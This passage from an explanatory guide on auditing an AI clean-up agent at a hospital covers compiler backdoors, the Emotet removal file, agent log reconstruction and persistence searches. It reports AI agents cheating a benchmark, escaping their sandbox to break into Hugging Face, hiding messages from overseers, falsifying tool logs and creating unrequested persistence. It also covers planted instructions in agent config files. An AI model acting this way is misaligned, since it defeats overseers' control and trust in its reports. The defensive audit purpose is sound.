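- T, the computers and the program that compares the files contain no backdoor that would affect this test in the same way as one in A.
- T understands every construct in s in the way that s requires.
- The settings and other inputs that affect the result are the same for A1 and B2.
- The compiler that s describes is deterministic, so it always gives the same output for the same input.

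If one of the last three fails, the result is usually a mismatch, which is a false alarm. If the first fails, an infected compiler can pass. *Certified Compilation based on Gödel Numbers* (2025) objects that the method presupposes a trusted compiler. Wheeler replies that T can be malicious as long as it does not contain the matching backdoor. The defender can also choose T after the attack, or write a small, slow compiler for this one job. An attacker would need to have planted the backdoor in every compiler the defender might choose.

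The 2005 method covered only compilers that compile themselves. Wheeler (2009), in *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, removed that restriction, gave a formal proof, and tested four compilers, one of them deliberately corrupted. A perfect match shows only that the source and the binary correspond. If the source contains a backdoor, the binary does too, so somebody still has to read the source.

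Malka and colleagues found a gap in how people usually apply these checks. The Linux distribution NixOS builds itself from a set of ready-made tools, and they tampered with one of these, strip, which removes unneeded information from finished programs. Each copy of strip processes the next one, so the infection passed from copy to copy. Of the 3,791 programs they could run from the command line in the finished system, 3,790 were infected, yet no functional test failed. The one uninfected program was Firefox, whose build skips strip.

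A rebuilder who starts from the same ready-made tools reproduces this infection exactly. Double-compiling doesn't catch it either if the checker changes the compiler but uses the same strip on both sides. Wheeler's paper allows for a wider test, in which A stands for all the build tools, or even the whole operating system. Another remedy is to build the tools from readable source, starting with very little ready-made code. GNU Guix starts with a few hundred bytes, according to Malka and colleagues. At least one of the hospital's rebuilders should therefore get its build tools from a different starting point. For a single night's clean-up, though, the hospital is much less likely to face this attack than a supplier whose program nobody can rebuild.

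### The Emotet removal file

An outsider without the source code can still reverse-engineer the binary by translating its instructions back into a more readable form and watching what it does on an isolated computer. Researchers did this in 2021 with a file that police had made.

Emotet was malware that infected computers mainly through email and then installed other criminals' programs on them. It appeared to have infected about 1.6 million computers between April 2020 and January 2021, according to FBI agent Newman (2021) in *Application for a Warrant by Telephone or Other Reliable Electronic Means*. In January 2021, police in several countries took over Emotet's servers. Infected computers contacted the servers about every fifteen minutes and downloaded updates from them. From about 26 January, they received an update made by police. Germany's federal police, the BKA, led this part of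 the operation, according to SearchSecurity's *Remaining Emotet infections uninstalled by German police*.

Newman told the court that the file would change Emotet's encryption keys and replace its list of criminal servers with a list of police servers. The police servers would record the computers' internet addresses so that the authorities could notify victims, but would not collect their contents. The file would not remove other malware that Emotet had already installed. Newman did not mention in the affidavit, dated 22 February, that the file would later remove Emotet.

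Hasherezade and Segura (2021), two outside researchers at the security company Malwarebytes, examined the file and found that it repeatedly compared the computer's clock with a deadline, 25 April 2021, and ran a removal routine once the deadline had passed. Another researcher had earlier reported the date as 25 March, reading the month number 3 as March, but the code counts months from zero, so 3 means April.

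Emotet had two ways to survive a restart. With administrator rights, it installed itself as a service, a program that Windows runs in the background. Otherwise it added a run key, an entry in the Windows registry (a database of settings) that starts a program when the user logs in. The removal routine deleted the service and the run key, tried to move its own file to the temporary files folder, then shut down.

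The move failed because the programmers passed a 0 where they needed a 1 when asking Windows for an unused file name. The 0 made Windows also create a file with that name, which blocked the move. The police program therefore stayed where it was, and the new file presumably stayed in the temporary folder. Hasherezade and Segura judged the program harmless, since nothing would start it again. But if the hospital's agent made the same mistake, both files would be remnants unless the agreed list included them.

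Until the deadline, the file behaved much like ordinary Emotet. It loaded a second component that closely resembled the criminals' version and contacted a server that the police now controlled. If the file was not yet installed on the computer, it copied itself to a new folder under a random name and arranged to start again after a reboot, so anyone who ran it on a clean computer before the deadline would have installed it there.

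The analysis was a strong check on the file's design. It revealed the removal date, confirmed the contact with police servers, and exposed a mistake that the authorities had apparently missed. It could not show which computers had removed the malware, what the police servers stored, or whether every computer had received the same version of the file. In an article by Duo, a security company, Segura pointed out that the police would know how many computers had received the file but not how many had run the removal routine. Antivirus programs might have quarantined the file during the three-month wait. A comment in Information Security Buzz urged police to publish such files for analysts to examine. A published hash would also have let owners compare their own copy with the official one.

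The file left other malware in place, as Newman had said it would. Duo's article names TrickBot, QakBot and IcedID as programs that could remain. In November 2021, the TrickBot network began to distribute Emotet again.

### Why an AI agent is harder to inspect

The Emotet file had one deadline and a short, fixed removal routine, so a patient reader could work out what it would do. An AI agent's program is usually a loop that sends a language model its instructions and the latest results, carries out the action the model returns, and starts again. Reading the code shows which actions are possible but not which ones the agent will take, because that depends on the model's output.

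That choice depends on the model's weights, billions of numbers set during training, which nobody can read the way a programmer reads source code. It also depends on the prompt, whose instructions the model may not follow, and on whatever the agent finds on the hospital's computers, including any text an attacker has planted there. Thompson's problem is harder to solve here, because training could have given the model a hidden response to some phrase, and an auditor can't realistically retrain a large model to see whether the same weights come out.

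The same agent can act differently each time it is given the same task, because models usually generate text partly at random. In the PocketAgents trials, at least one agent running on GPT-4o mini blocked the attack in some runs but not in others.

An agent may also write programs while it runs. If it writes a script at 01:30 to search for a new version of Dunlin, nobody can have reviewed that script before 22:00.

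The parties can still freeze much of the agent and record its hashes.

| Part | Can they hash it before the run? | What stays open |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's program and libraries | Yes, and the auditor can rebuild them | Which actions the model will request |
| The model weights | Yes, if the operator has them. If another company runs the model, that company has to supply the hash. | How the model will respond to new material |
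| The prompt, the descriptions of its tools and the settings for random choice | Yes | Whether the model will follow the prompt |
| What the agent reads during the run | No | All of it, until the log records it |
| Programs the agent writes | No | All of them, although the log store can receive each one before it starts |

Comparing these hashes shows whether the agent running at the hospital is the one that was tested, but not how it will behave. If the model's supplier installs a new version after the tests, the results no longer describe the agent in use.

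Permissions have to limit whatever the hashes do not cover. In the hospital case, the action manifest sets the limits and a separate program can enforce them. That program is ordinary code, probably short, so every check in this section works on it. Since the manifest has no command for running a new script, the agent could write one but not start it. A hospital that wants more flexibility could allow scripts to run in an isolated area where they can read copies of files but change nothing on the real machines. Permissions do not guarantee good judgement, however. An agent allowed to patch every computer may patch an intensive-care machine at a dangerous moment.

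### Trial runs in a copy of the hospital

Repeated trials give some evidence about that judgement. The company could build virtual copies of 40 typical hospital computers, infect some with Dunlin, and run the frozen agent there 100 times. The auditor would count forbidden requests, damaged machines and leftover files. Trials can also catch simple mistakes. If someone had run the Emotet file on a test computer with the clock set past 25 April, the leftover program would have been easy to see.

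Trials without a forbidden request do not prove that the agent will make none on the real night. One hundred runs on 40 computers give 4,000 visits to a computer, as many as the agent will make that night. If it makes a forbidden request on one visit in 1,333, independently each time, the chance of seeing none in 4,000 visits is about 5%, so a clean result does not firmly exclude that rate. At that rate, the agent would make about three forbidden requests on the night, and the enforcing program would have to refuse them all.

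The calculation also assumes that the copies resemble the hospital's systems. They may lack the old laboratory computer that confuses the agent, and a model that recognises a test may behave differently during it. The auditor can make the trials harder by planting misleading instructions in files, breaking a network connection halfway through, or stopping the agent in the middle of a patch. If the agent leaves anything on the copies, such as a temporary folder or an altered setting, investigators can look for the same traces on the real computers the next morning.

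## Reconstructing what an autonomous agent did

On the morning after the run, the auditor has the agent's report, the signed manifest, the baseline and several logs. To test the scope claim, the auditor has to work out what the agent did without relying on the report. This takes five steps:

1. Collect records from places that different people control.
2. Convert their times to one clock.
3. Match each logged action to the effect it should have had.
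4. List the effects that have no logged cause and the logged actions that had no effect.
5. Compare the result with the manifest.

Probably the best public example comes from an attack rather than a defensive intervention. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and datasets. The intrusion was unintended and unauthorised. It is a useful example because its forensic record is very full and several groups with different evidence have studied it.

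### The July 2026 intrusion

OpenAI was running the agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which each agent has to break into a test program through one specified flaw. This is impossible for an estimated 30–40% of the programs, and agents given those programs began looking for ways to cheat. They got out of their closed test environment, took over an outside machine, and used it to enter Hugging Face, where they looked for information about the benchmark. According to OpenAI, an unreleased research model drove most of the attack.

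Hugging Face cut off the agents' access on 13 July. Dubach notes in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that the recovered activity had by then lasted about four and a half days, about two and a half of them inside Hugging Face's systems. An operator's report can be badly wrong even when it is honest, because OpenAI did not know at first that its agents were responsible. Willison (2026) recounts in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that OpenAI found out when it asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already done so.

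### Collecting independent records

Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), a timeline published on 27 July, reconstructs about 17,600 actions and groups them into about 6,280 clusters. While shutting the agents out, Hugging Face retrieved some of their logs from the outside machine they had used as a base. It turned these into a list of commands and compared them with its own platform's logs, according to the summary quoted by Schneier (2026) in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*. The two sources complement each other because the agents had full control of the outside machine and could have edited its logs, while Hugging Face's own logs covered only what reached Hugging Face.

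A third source, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), changed the earlier account. It describes the results of six days' work at OpenAI by two staff members of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They had about 1,300 transcripts, each recording one agent's reasoning, commands and results.

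Hugging Face had described the attacker as "the agent" and inferred that it wanted to steal the test solutions. The transcripts showed that about 700 agents took part in the attack, and they seemed mainly to want to know how the scoring program worked. Hugging Face had most of the actions right, but it could not tell from its records how many agents were acting or why.

Outsiders found further traces that neither company had given them. SC Media's *Dead drops in public* (2026) reports that a threat-intelligence company catalogued 544 files in two public repositories where the agents had stored tools and stolen data, and retrieved 510 of them. Swarm traces' *Revealing the details of how OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face*, published in September, describes almost a million public web links that the agents had created to carry pieces of code and data. Swarm traces' researchers decoded more than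 80,000 items from these links. Hugging Face confirmed that the items duplicated material from its own investigation, but it had not known about the list of links, which had been public for more than two months.

This is good evidence that Hugging Face correctly reconstructed the contents of the attack. It also shows that investigators can know what an agent took without knowing everywhere it put a copy.

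### Hidden messages between agents

OpenAI meant to isolate the agents from one another, but they all fetched software from the same internal store, where any agent could create folders visible to the rest. On the evening of 8 July, an agent stuck on an impossible task put a request for help in a folder's name. Within three hours, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages this way. By the end of 13 July, about 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files on this unsanctioned message board.

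An auditor who looked only for emails or direct connections between agents would have found nothing. If the security company runs 20 copies of its agent at the hospital, the auditor should list every place where one copy can write and another can read, such as shared folders, the update server and even the event records, and make sure someone keeps a record of each.

Names on such a board are weak evidence of who wrote a message. One agent admitted that it had accidentally posted under another's name and triggered an unwanted response. Some agents then began to sign their messages, but at least one acted on a signed message without checking the signature. Wijk and colleagues therefore traced messages back to the transcripts of the agents that had written them. Similarly, each copy at the hospital needs its own account, because the login records could not distinguish 20 copies sharing the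 night's one administrator account.

Messages can also affect later runs. OpenAI erased an earlier board on 6 July by replacing the software store, but by 8 July the agents had begun a new board. A later group of agents rediscovered the new board after 13 July and adopted its method of signing messages. Even a harmless-looking text file that the hospital's agent leaves for its successor is a remnant, and it could change what the next agent does.

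### Putting the records on one clock

Computers' clocks disagree, sometimes by minutes, so ordering events by their timestamps can make a cause look like an effect. The hospital's recorders send a message every few seconds, so the auditor can measure each clock's error by comparing the message's timestamp with the time it reached the log store.

Suppose computer 2260 stamps a message 22:06:10 and the store receives it at 22:04:00. Apart from a short network delay, the computer's clock is 2 minutes 10 seconds fast, so the auditor subtracts 2 minutes 10 seconds from its entries. If the difference has grown to 2 minutes 16 seconds by 04:00, the clock gained about a second an hour, and the auditor can increase the correction gradually. A sudden jump in the difference means something reset the clock, which the auditor should investigate. The auditor should also check which time zone each log uses,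 since the hospital's computers may record local time while a cloud service records UTC.

The transcripts from OpenAI had approximate start and end times but no times for individual actions, and OpenAI said it could not feasibly reconstruct those in the time available. Wijk and colleagues estimated them instead. Their estimates are good enough to follow the attack over hours, but probably not to tell which of two events a few seconds apart came first. The files in the public repositories give more precise times for part of the attack, because the threat-intelligence company's system recorded their uploads to the second, from 17:01:52 UTC on 11 July until 01:38:36 the next morning.

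### Matching actions to effects

For every action in the agent's log, the auditor looks for the expected effect in a record the agent could not change. The auditor also looks for the cause of each change since the baseline. For computer 2260, the result might look like this.

| Corrected time | Agent's log | Independent record | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22:04 | Deletes a Dunlin file | The file is in the baseline but not in the morning's list | Match |
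| 22:06 | Installs the patch | The changed program has the manufacturer's published hash | Match |
| 22:07 | Deletes a second Dunlin file and reports success | The file is still there | Action with no effect |
| 22:09 | No entry | The network recorder captured a transfer from the patient database | Effect with no logged cause |
| Between 23:00 and midnight | No entry | A new scheduled job is in the midnight list but not the 23:00 one | Effect with no logged cause |

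A new scheduled job may not be the agent's work, so the auditor checks the update server's records and asks who was on duty. Any change that nobody can explain stays on the list of changes the agent may have made.

A logged action with no matching effect may have failed. Fortune (2026) reports that most of the 17,600 actions in the July intrusion failed, so the list of such actions can be very long for an agent that tries many things. The auditor should begin with the actions logged as successful. If one of these has no matching effect, the agent misread the result, something later reversed the change, or the entry is false. For actions that only read data, the auditor has to check network or database records instead of looking for changes.

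Agents also produce a lot of noise. iTnews' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack mixed technical brilliance with incoherent noise* describes a review in which the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, found that the agents repeated actions that had already succeeded and filled logs with thousands of lines of incoherent text. The Alliance advises defenders to discard malformed commands as routine noise, which makes sense during an attack, when time is short. An auditor should mark these commands but keep them, because a command that looks like nonsense may match an unexplained change.

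### Stolen secrets, published software and network traffic

Matching works only if investigators can read the records. The agents had split up, scrambled and compressed much of the data they sent. According to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026), a plain search of the logs recovered only 25% of the secrets (such as passwords and access keys) that Hugging Face found after decoding the traffic. A team that relied on the plain search would have revoked only those secrets and left the rest working.

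Hugging Face was partly lucky, because the agents had left their encryption keys behind. If the agents had deleted the keys, investigators might have known only that data had left, and how much. At the hospital, the auditor should put every transfer that nobody can decode on the list of unexplained effects. This should include transfers to addresses the hospital trusts, because the agents in July sent some of their stolen data out through Hugging Face's own public datasets.

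The agents had also gained permission to change Hugging Face's source code, so the company had to check whether they had tampered with software that other people download. It compared the hashes of its published packages and container images (ready-to-run bundles of software) with the expected values, and they matched. It also found no unauthorised changes to the source code or to the automated steps that build it.

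The source has to be checked as well as the package digest, because a package built from altered source still matches the digest recorded during that build. Comparing digests is also unreliable if the agent can overwrite the expected digest, so that digest has to be stored somewhere the agent can't reach.

The threat-intelligence company found evidence, in files from the public repositories, of a change to a container image whose purpose it could not determine. This doesn't contradict Hugging Face, whose check covered published images. But an audit would list the change as unexplained until somebody identified the image and what had happened to it.

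Hugging Face concluded from network flow records that nobody had extracted data in bulk from an internal database the agents had read. These records list the connections between machines and the amount of data transferred. They are reasonable evidence if they cover every route out, because a large copy needs a large transfer. They can't rule out a small theft, because a password takes up only a few dozen bytes and wouldn't stand out from the other traffic.

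### Tracing a sample to test completeness

An auditor with two records of the same events can use one to estimate how much is missing from the other. Wijk and colleagues took 100 random messages from the board, excluding pieces of files, and searched the transcripts for the action that wrote each one. They concluded that the agents in their set accounted for well over 95% of the board's activity between 7 and 13 July. But most of the transcripts had small gaps, partly because system resets erased recent entries. Allowing for these gaps, the transcripts covered a bit over 90% of the agents' activity on the board.

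A sample of 100 messages gives only a rough estimate. If an auditor can trace 90 of them, the true share of traceable messages is probably between 82% and 95%. If the transcripts lacked 3% of the messages, the auditor would still trace all 100 about one time in twenty (0.97^100 ≈ 0.048).

The hospital's auditor could test whether the agent's log is complete by taking 100 random changes from the comparison with the baseline and looking for each in the log. The auditor could also test whether the log's entries are true by taking 100 of them and looking for their effects.

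The agents also communicated outside the board, including through outside file-sharing services and Hugging Face datasets, and tracing messages from the board can't reveal those exchanges. OpenAI estimated that the board contained at least 95% of the messages that went through the software store. Wijk and colleagues scanned the transcripts for use of other channels and thought these had carried only a small minority of the relevant communication. The scan would have missed any channel that left no trace in the transcripts.

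How the records were selected matters as much as how many there are. OpenAI first provided about 285 transcripts, which it had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. Such a set is a poor guide to what the other agents on the board were doing. For the investigators' third visit, OpenAI added a set of 1,196 transcripts found by searching for use of the board, some of which were already in the first set. The investigators learned only then that "PHASEONE" was an agent's name and not a stage in a joint project, as they had thought. The hospital's auditor should ask for every record that fits a simple rule, such as all entries from the agent's account between 22:00 and 04:00, rather than accept a selection of relevant ones.

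### The agent's own log as evidence

Wijk and colleagues found falsified tool records (entries for the commands an agent ran and the results it got) in about 7% of the transcripts. All the falsifications they found were small tests and easy to spot. The researchers could not rule out having missed subtler ones, so the true share may be higher.

The agents wanted to deceive an automated scorer that they wrongly believed would read their transcripts. The hospital's agent would be right to expect someone to read its log. A tamper-evident log would preserve any false entries the agent wrote.

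The agent's own log can point to a breach of the manifest but can't rule one out. If an entry describes opening a patient record, the auditor has good reason to investigate even when no other source shows it. The absence of such an entry is, on its own, very weak evidence that the agent opened no patient records. Entries become useful support for the scope claim when a recorder outside the agent's control captured the same action, and the auditor should report how many entries have this corroboration.

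The auditor should also ask for the agent's written reasoning. In July, at least 20% of the agents in the transcripts expressed interest in tampering with their records and didn't seem interested in hiding it. Another model might not write down its plans so freely, so reasoning that shows no sign of tampering is only weak evidence that the agent left its records alone.

### Using AI to read the records

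No small team could have read the July records in the time available, because many of the transcripts ran to millions of tokens, the word fragments that language models process. Hugging Face had less material but still used AI to analyse it. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the analysis of more than 17,000 events took hours instead of days.

Hugging Face first tried commercial models over the internet, but their safety filters blocked the work because the evidence consisted of real attack commands. It then ran GLM-5.2, a model with downloadable weights, on its own machines, which also kept the stolen credentials in-house. An auditor should find out before the run whether the chosen model will accept such material.

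Wijk and colleagues used GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse agent transcripts, with roughly $400,000 in free credits from OpenAI. The model produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, too much for them to check fully. It made errors and poor judgements, some of which they took a while to catch, and they expect that others remain. It also often adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript it was reading, so its summaries may be too charitable about deception or exaggerate how impressive the agents' work was. They think a competent person with enough time would have avoided most of these errors.

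Another problem was that GPT-5.6 Sol, which analysed the transcripts, had also run about 5% of the agents in the incident. The investigators noticed no lies in its analysis but were not confident they would have caught any. They worried that reading transcripts full of agents cooperating might make the model more likely to join in. An auditor can reduce this risk by using a model from a different developer, though any model may be swayed by text in the records it reads.

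The investigators, Wijk and colleagues, also disclosed a possible bias. They write that they knew their report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in, and that this influenced judgement calls in drafting and redaction, but they stand by their conclusions.

The hospital needs much less AI analysis, even with 37.8 million log entries. Its manifest allows only a few commands, most with predictable effects, so an ordinary program can do most of the matching and leave the rest to a model. The model should cite the log entries behind each finding so that a person can look them up. Somebody should also read a random sample of the entries it marked harmless, since checking only its alarms would not reveal what it had missed. The auditor could also add 20 fake records of forbidden actions to a copy of the log and count how many the model reports.

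### Comparing the result with the manifest

This step was simple in July. ExploitGym's instructions allowed the agents to use only the specified flaw, so the whole attack on Hugging Face was prohibited. At the hospital, most actions will be close to what the manifest allows, so the auditor has to check the target, command, data and time of each one.

The order of events can determine whether the agent broke its manifest. Suppose the agent deletes a new version of Dunlin at 01:40:05, and the hospital adds that file's hash to the approved list at 01:40:20. If the corrected clocks agree to within a second, the agent broke the manifest by deleting the file before the hospital approved the deletion. If the clocks could be half a minute apart, the auditor can't tell which happened first.

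The parties should agree beforehand whether a failed attempt to exceed the agent's limits refutes the scope claim. For example, if the agent asks to open a patient record and the enforcing program refuses, the record is unaffected, but the agent still tried to open it. The auditor should list failed attempts either way, because the next hospital may have a weaker enforcing program.

Some changes will probably remain that nobody can attribute to the agent, Dunlin or the staff. The auditor should report them as unexplained and give their number and location, for instance nine changes on six computers. Those computers are a sensible place to start searching for remnants.

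## Searching for programs, accounts and settings left behind

A search for remnants examines the machines as they are the next morning, so it can find things that no recorder captured. At the hospital, the search starts with the six computers whose changes nobody could explain.

### Where a remnant can sit

To do further harm, a remnant usually needs either something that restarts it or something that lets a person or program back in. *CyberPersistBench* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) measures how well AI agents can set up both kinds of persistence, and sorts the methods into seven classes and 46 mechanisms. The table below adds network rules and the instruction files of AI agents, which the benchmark leaves out.

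| Place | Record to examine | Sign to look for |
|---|---|---|
| Start-up entries and scheduled jobs | The operating system's lists of jobs and of programs that start at boot or login | A new entry, or an old entry that now starts a different program |
| Services | The list of services, with the file and account each one uses | A new service, or a changed file or account behind an old one |
| Altered programs and add-ons | Hashes of programs, shared libraries and plug-ins | A hash that matches neither the baseline nor the manufacturer's list |
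| Accounts and keys | Accounts, group memberships, login keys and trusted certificates | A new key on an old account, or a new administrator |
| Cloud roles | The cloud provider's list of permissions and its log of changes to them | An application or account that gained rights during the run |
| Build pipelines | The pipeline's instructions and their history | A step or branch that nobody on the team wrote |
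| Network rules | Settings of firewalls, routers and name servers | An opening or a block that is not on the agreed list |
| AI agents' files | Settings, saved memory, standing instructions and add-ons | A command that runs when a session or folder opens, or an instruction with no known author |

Cloud roles, build pipelines and network rules are mostly stored outside the 4,000 computers, so copying every disk would not capture them. The people who run those systems have to export the records. Firmware also needs separate methods, because an ordinary disk copy leaves it out.

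Names and dates are unreliable evidence of what was left behind, because whoever creates a file can choose both. Help Net Security's *The TASK#STOMP Windows backdoor takes Wi-Fi passwords, screenshots, and business files* describes malware that the security company Securonix analysed. The malware gave its scheduled jobs names like those of Windows components, kept its files in a folder named to resemble Windows' own antivirus service, and backdated several files to January 2024. An investigator who looked only at files dated to the night of the infection would have missed the backdated ones. Comparing the system with an earlier baseline avoids this problem, because a file missing from the baseline is new, whatever its date.

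The same malware could restart in at least five ways, through four scheduled jobs and a copy in the Windows Startup folder, which runs programs at login. Securonix warns that if someone removes only one, the others may be able to rebuild the infection. An auditor who finds one remnant on a computer should therefore search it more thoroughly. The hospital should wait until the search is complete, then remove everything in one pass.

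### Build pipelines and the May 2026 npm campaign

A build pipeline is the automated process that turns source code into finished programs. The hospital's software suppliers have pipelines, and its IT department may have one too.

In May 2026, attackers hijacked the release pipeline of TanStack, a project that publishes JavaScript packages on npm, a public store of reusable code. They published 84 malicious versions of 42 packages within six minutes, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Mini Shai-Hulud Hits TanStack npm Packages*. The packages carried valid signed records of their origin because they came from the project's own pipeline. Such a record identifies the pipeline that made a package but doesn't show whether an attacker controlled that pipeline.

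The malware stole credentials and added two steps to its victims' pipelines. *Mini Shai-Hulud Worm Compromises TanStack, Mistral AI, Guardrails AI & More Packages* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports that these steps collected stored secrets and sent them to an outside server. Checking signatures on the finished programs would not have exposed the added steps, so somebody has to read the pipeline's instructions and find out who wrote each one.

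### Settings and instructions that AI agents load

The malware also wrote itself into the settings of the code editor VS Code and of Claude Code, an AI agent that writes and runs code. Both entries remain after the programmer uninstalls the infected package, according to Akamai's *Mini Shai-Hulud*.

Another wave followed the next week. Sonar's *Mini Shai-Hulud targets AI coding agents* explains that when a programmer opens a project in Claude Code, a command in the project's settings starts the malware without showing anything on the screen. The same thing happens when the programmer switches to another project. CyberScoop's *Mini Shai-Hulud returns, compromising hundreds of npm packages* adds that this wave installed a background service on Linux and macOS that checked for new commands every hour. Removing the package would have left both the service and the altered settings in place.

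Clearing the agent's conversation would not have helped, because that removes only the text the model has received and produced in the current session, and the malicious command was in a file on the disk. Replacing the model would not have helped either, because Claude Code, the ordinary program around the model, runs the command when a session begins, without the model's involvement.

Other agent files take effect when the model reads them. Many agents load a text file of standing instructions at the start of every session. *AgentWorm* (2026) describes a framework that always adds such files to the model's instructions, which the model then treats as authoritative without checking whether they are legitimate. An instruction planted in one of these files reaches the model in every new conversation. It would also reach a replacement model, though that model might not follow it.

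*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (Matsuoka, 2026) lists further places where an instruction can outlast a session, including saved memories, document collections that the agent searches, descriptions of its tools, and add-ons such as skills and plug-ins. Each needs its own clean-up. Deleting a malicious email may leave behind a memory that the agent formed from it, and replacing only the model leaves a malicious skill in place.

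The security company's agent may keep its memory on the company's own servers, which the hospital can't search. That memory could contain a map of the hospital's network or a note for the next run. The auditor should ask the company for copies of the agent's memory, instructions and add-ons from before and after the night, and compare them the same way as copies of a disk.

Searchers should look for any setting that runs code automatically, as well as for known files. OpenSourceMalware recommends checking every code project for a task that runs when someone opens the folder and that nobody on the team wrote, because several groups of attackers use this method. It also lists commands that run when an agent's session starts. A search limited to Claude Code would be too narrow. According to SafeDep's *Config Files That Run Code*, a later worm called Miasma used seven configuration files belonging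 to four programming tools and three package managers. Lists of known hashes also go out of date as attackers reuse the code. Microsoft found a variant of the May malware in more than 400 npm packages from unrelated publishers.

### Persistence that nobody requested

The hospital's agent has a useful job and no instruction to stay, but it could still make itself persist. In *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) built an experimental worm that used a language model to plan its spread, and released it in an isolated network of 33 virtual machines. They deliberately gave it no features for surviving removal, but it created some in two runs. In one, it registered a copy of itself as a service so that the machine would restart the copy if somebody stopped it. In the other, it scheduled a job that relaunched the copy at intervals.

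Guan and colleagues had not asked for this behaviour or rewarded it, and they think the agent inferred it from its general objective of keeping a copy running. It is weaker evidence about how a clean-up agent would behave, because a worm's purpose is to spread and this one's designers had given it a tool for keeping access to the machines it took over. Creating a scheduled job differs little from using that tool.

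But an agent does not need a harmful goal to follow the reasoning that probably led to the job. Suppose the hospital tells its agent to patch every computer, and some laptops need a restart before the patch takes effect. A scheduled job that retries the patch after the restart would help the agent finish its task. The job would also be a form of persistence, and it would be a remnant if the manifest did not list it.

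After each run, Guan and colleagues checked where the worm had spread with a separate program, which used its own credentials to log in to every machine and looked for running copies, services and traces of earlier launches. They did not rely on the worm's logs, because the worm could rewrite its own code, including the part that produced the logs. Another program tested from outside whether the worm still had control.

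Even people who know exactly what they are looking for can miss something. In another run, the researchers tried to stop the worm by hand on a network of 33 machines they had built, but they missed one copy. That copy still had the passwords the worm had collected, and it spread through the network again.

### How well agents can set up persistence

CyberPersistBench measures, under controlled conditions, how often agents achieve persistence when they try, which two runs with unrequested persistence cannot show. Each of its 203 main tasks gives an agent limited access to a machine that an attacker has supposedly already entered, and asks it to make a supplied program persist there. The program, called a canary, is harmless and only reports back when it runs.

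After the agent finishes, an evaluator program withdraws the agent's original access, stops processes, restarts services and, depending on the task, reboots or rebuilds the machine. At each stage it issues a new random code that the canary must report, so an old log entry can't be mistaken for current activity. The evaluator also checks which part of the operating system started the canary and, in tasks about keeping access, whether a login still works.

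Chen and colleagues score the result on six levels, and a task earns a level only if it has passed all the earlier ones.

| Level | What has to be true |
|---|---|
| 1 | The files or settings are correctly written |
| 2 | The operating system or application has accepted them |
| 3 | The canary or login works under normal conditions |
| 4 | It still works after the evaluator withdraws the original access |
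| 5 | It still works after services restart or processes stop |
| 6 | It still works after a reboot or rebuild |

A task counts as a success only if the machine's legitimate programs also remain healthy. When all five models ran in the same agent software, success ranged from 27.6% of tasks for Kimi K2.6 to 42.4% for GPT-5.6 Sol. GPT-5.6 Sol reached 44.8% with different software, but that figure excludes 22 tasks that the software's safety rules blocked in all three attempts. These figures count a task as solved if any of three attempts succeeded, so the single-attempt rate is probably lower.

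The agents' success rates fell most between the first two levels. GLM-5.2, for example, wrote correct files in 58.6% of tasks but got the system to accept them in only 43.3%. A failed attempt at persistence can therefore leave files that do nothing. The hospital's auditor should search for these inactive files as well as for active jobs and services, because the files are also remnants and may reveal what the agent was trying to do.

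Persistence that worked usually lasted. In every configuration, more than 90% of the tasks that reached level 3 also reached level 6. Withdrawing the agent's original access reduced the pass rate by at most 2.7 percentage points. If these results carry over to the hospital, disabling the agent's account at 04:00 will do very little against persistence the agent has already set up.

Security controls helped much more. On 128 tasks, Chen and colleagues turned on protections such as requiring new services to have a valid signature, and success rates fell from 18.8–40.6% to 5.5–13.3%. In some of the remaining successes, the agent had disabled or bypassed the control itself, so the auditor should also compare the hospital's security tool settings with the baseline.

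These rates are not estimates for the hospital's agent. The models in the benchmark had explicit instructions to persist, which makes success more likely than on an ordinary clean-up. But they also had restricted accounts and at most 40 turns per attempt, while the hospital's agent has an administrator account and six hours. The benchmark also does not measure how often a search would find the persistence afterwards, because its evaluator always checks for a canary specified in advance.

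### Memory before disk

The order of a search matters because some steps destroy the evidence that others need. For one computer, the order is:

1. Disconnect it from the network but leave it running.
2. Copy its memory, then save its own lists of files, jobs, services and running programs.
3. Switch it off and copy the whole disk.
4. Examine the copies on a separate, trusted computer.
5. Compare them with the baseline.
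6. Explain every difference.

Investigators should copy the memory first because most of its contents disappear when the power goes off. It holds the running programs, their network connections, and sometimes code that has no file on the disk. It may also hold the key to an encrypted disk. Without that key or a recovery key, a copy of the disk will be unreadable, so investigators should make sure they have one before switching anything off.

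The program that copies memory takes up some of it and overwrites whatever was there. Other programs keep running during the copying, so the first part of the copy may be a minute older than the last part and inconsistent with it. If the computer is a virtual machine, the hypervisor can pause it and copy its memory from outside, which avoids both problems.

In the May campaign, according to Infosecurity Magazine, the security company Wiz found a background program that checked a stolen access key every 60 seconds and could try to delete the user's files if somebody cancelled the key. Investigators who took the sensible first step of cancelling the key might have lost the files they needed. The program stopped by itself after 24 hours, so those who copied the memory two days later would not have found it running. Investigators should have copied the memory and disk at once and cancelled the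 key straight afterwards, because a stolen key that still works allows re-entry.

Shutting the computer down normally lets programs run final commands, which could delete evidence. Cutting the power prevents this but may damage files that the computer was writing. Medical staff have to decide whether anyone may disconnect an intensive-care machine at all.

The investigators then copy the disk through a device that blocks writes to it, calculate the hash of the copy and give that hash to the auditor. Everyone works on duplicates from then on, so a mistake does not alter the evidence.

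### Comparing two views of the same machine

A rootkit is malware that hides itself or other programs from the operating system's own lists. Investigators can look for one using cross-view comparison, which compares two lists of the computer's files. They first get a list from the running computer, then build a second list on a trusted computer from the raw contents of the disk copy. If a file is in the second list but not the first, something on the running computer may have hidden it.

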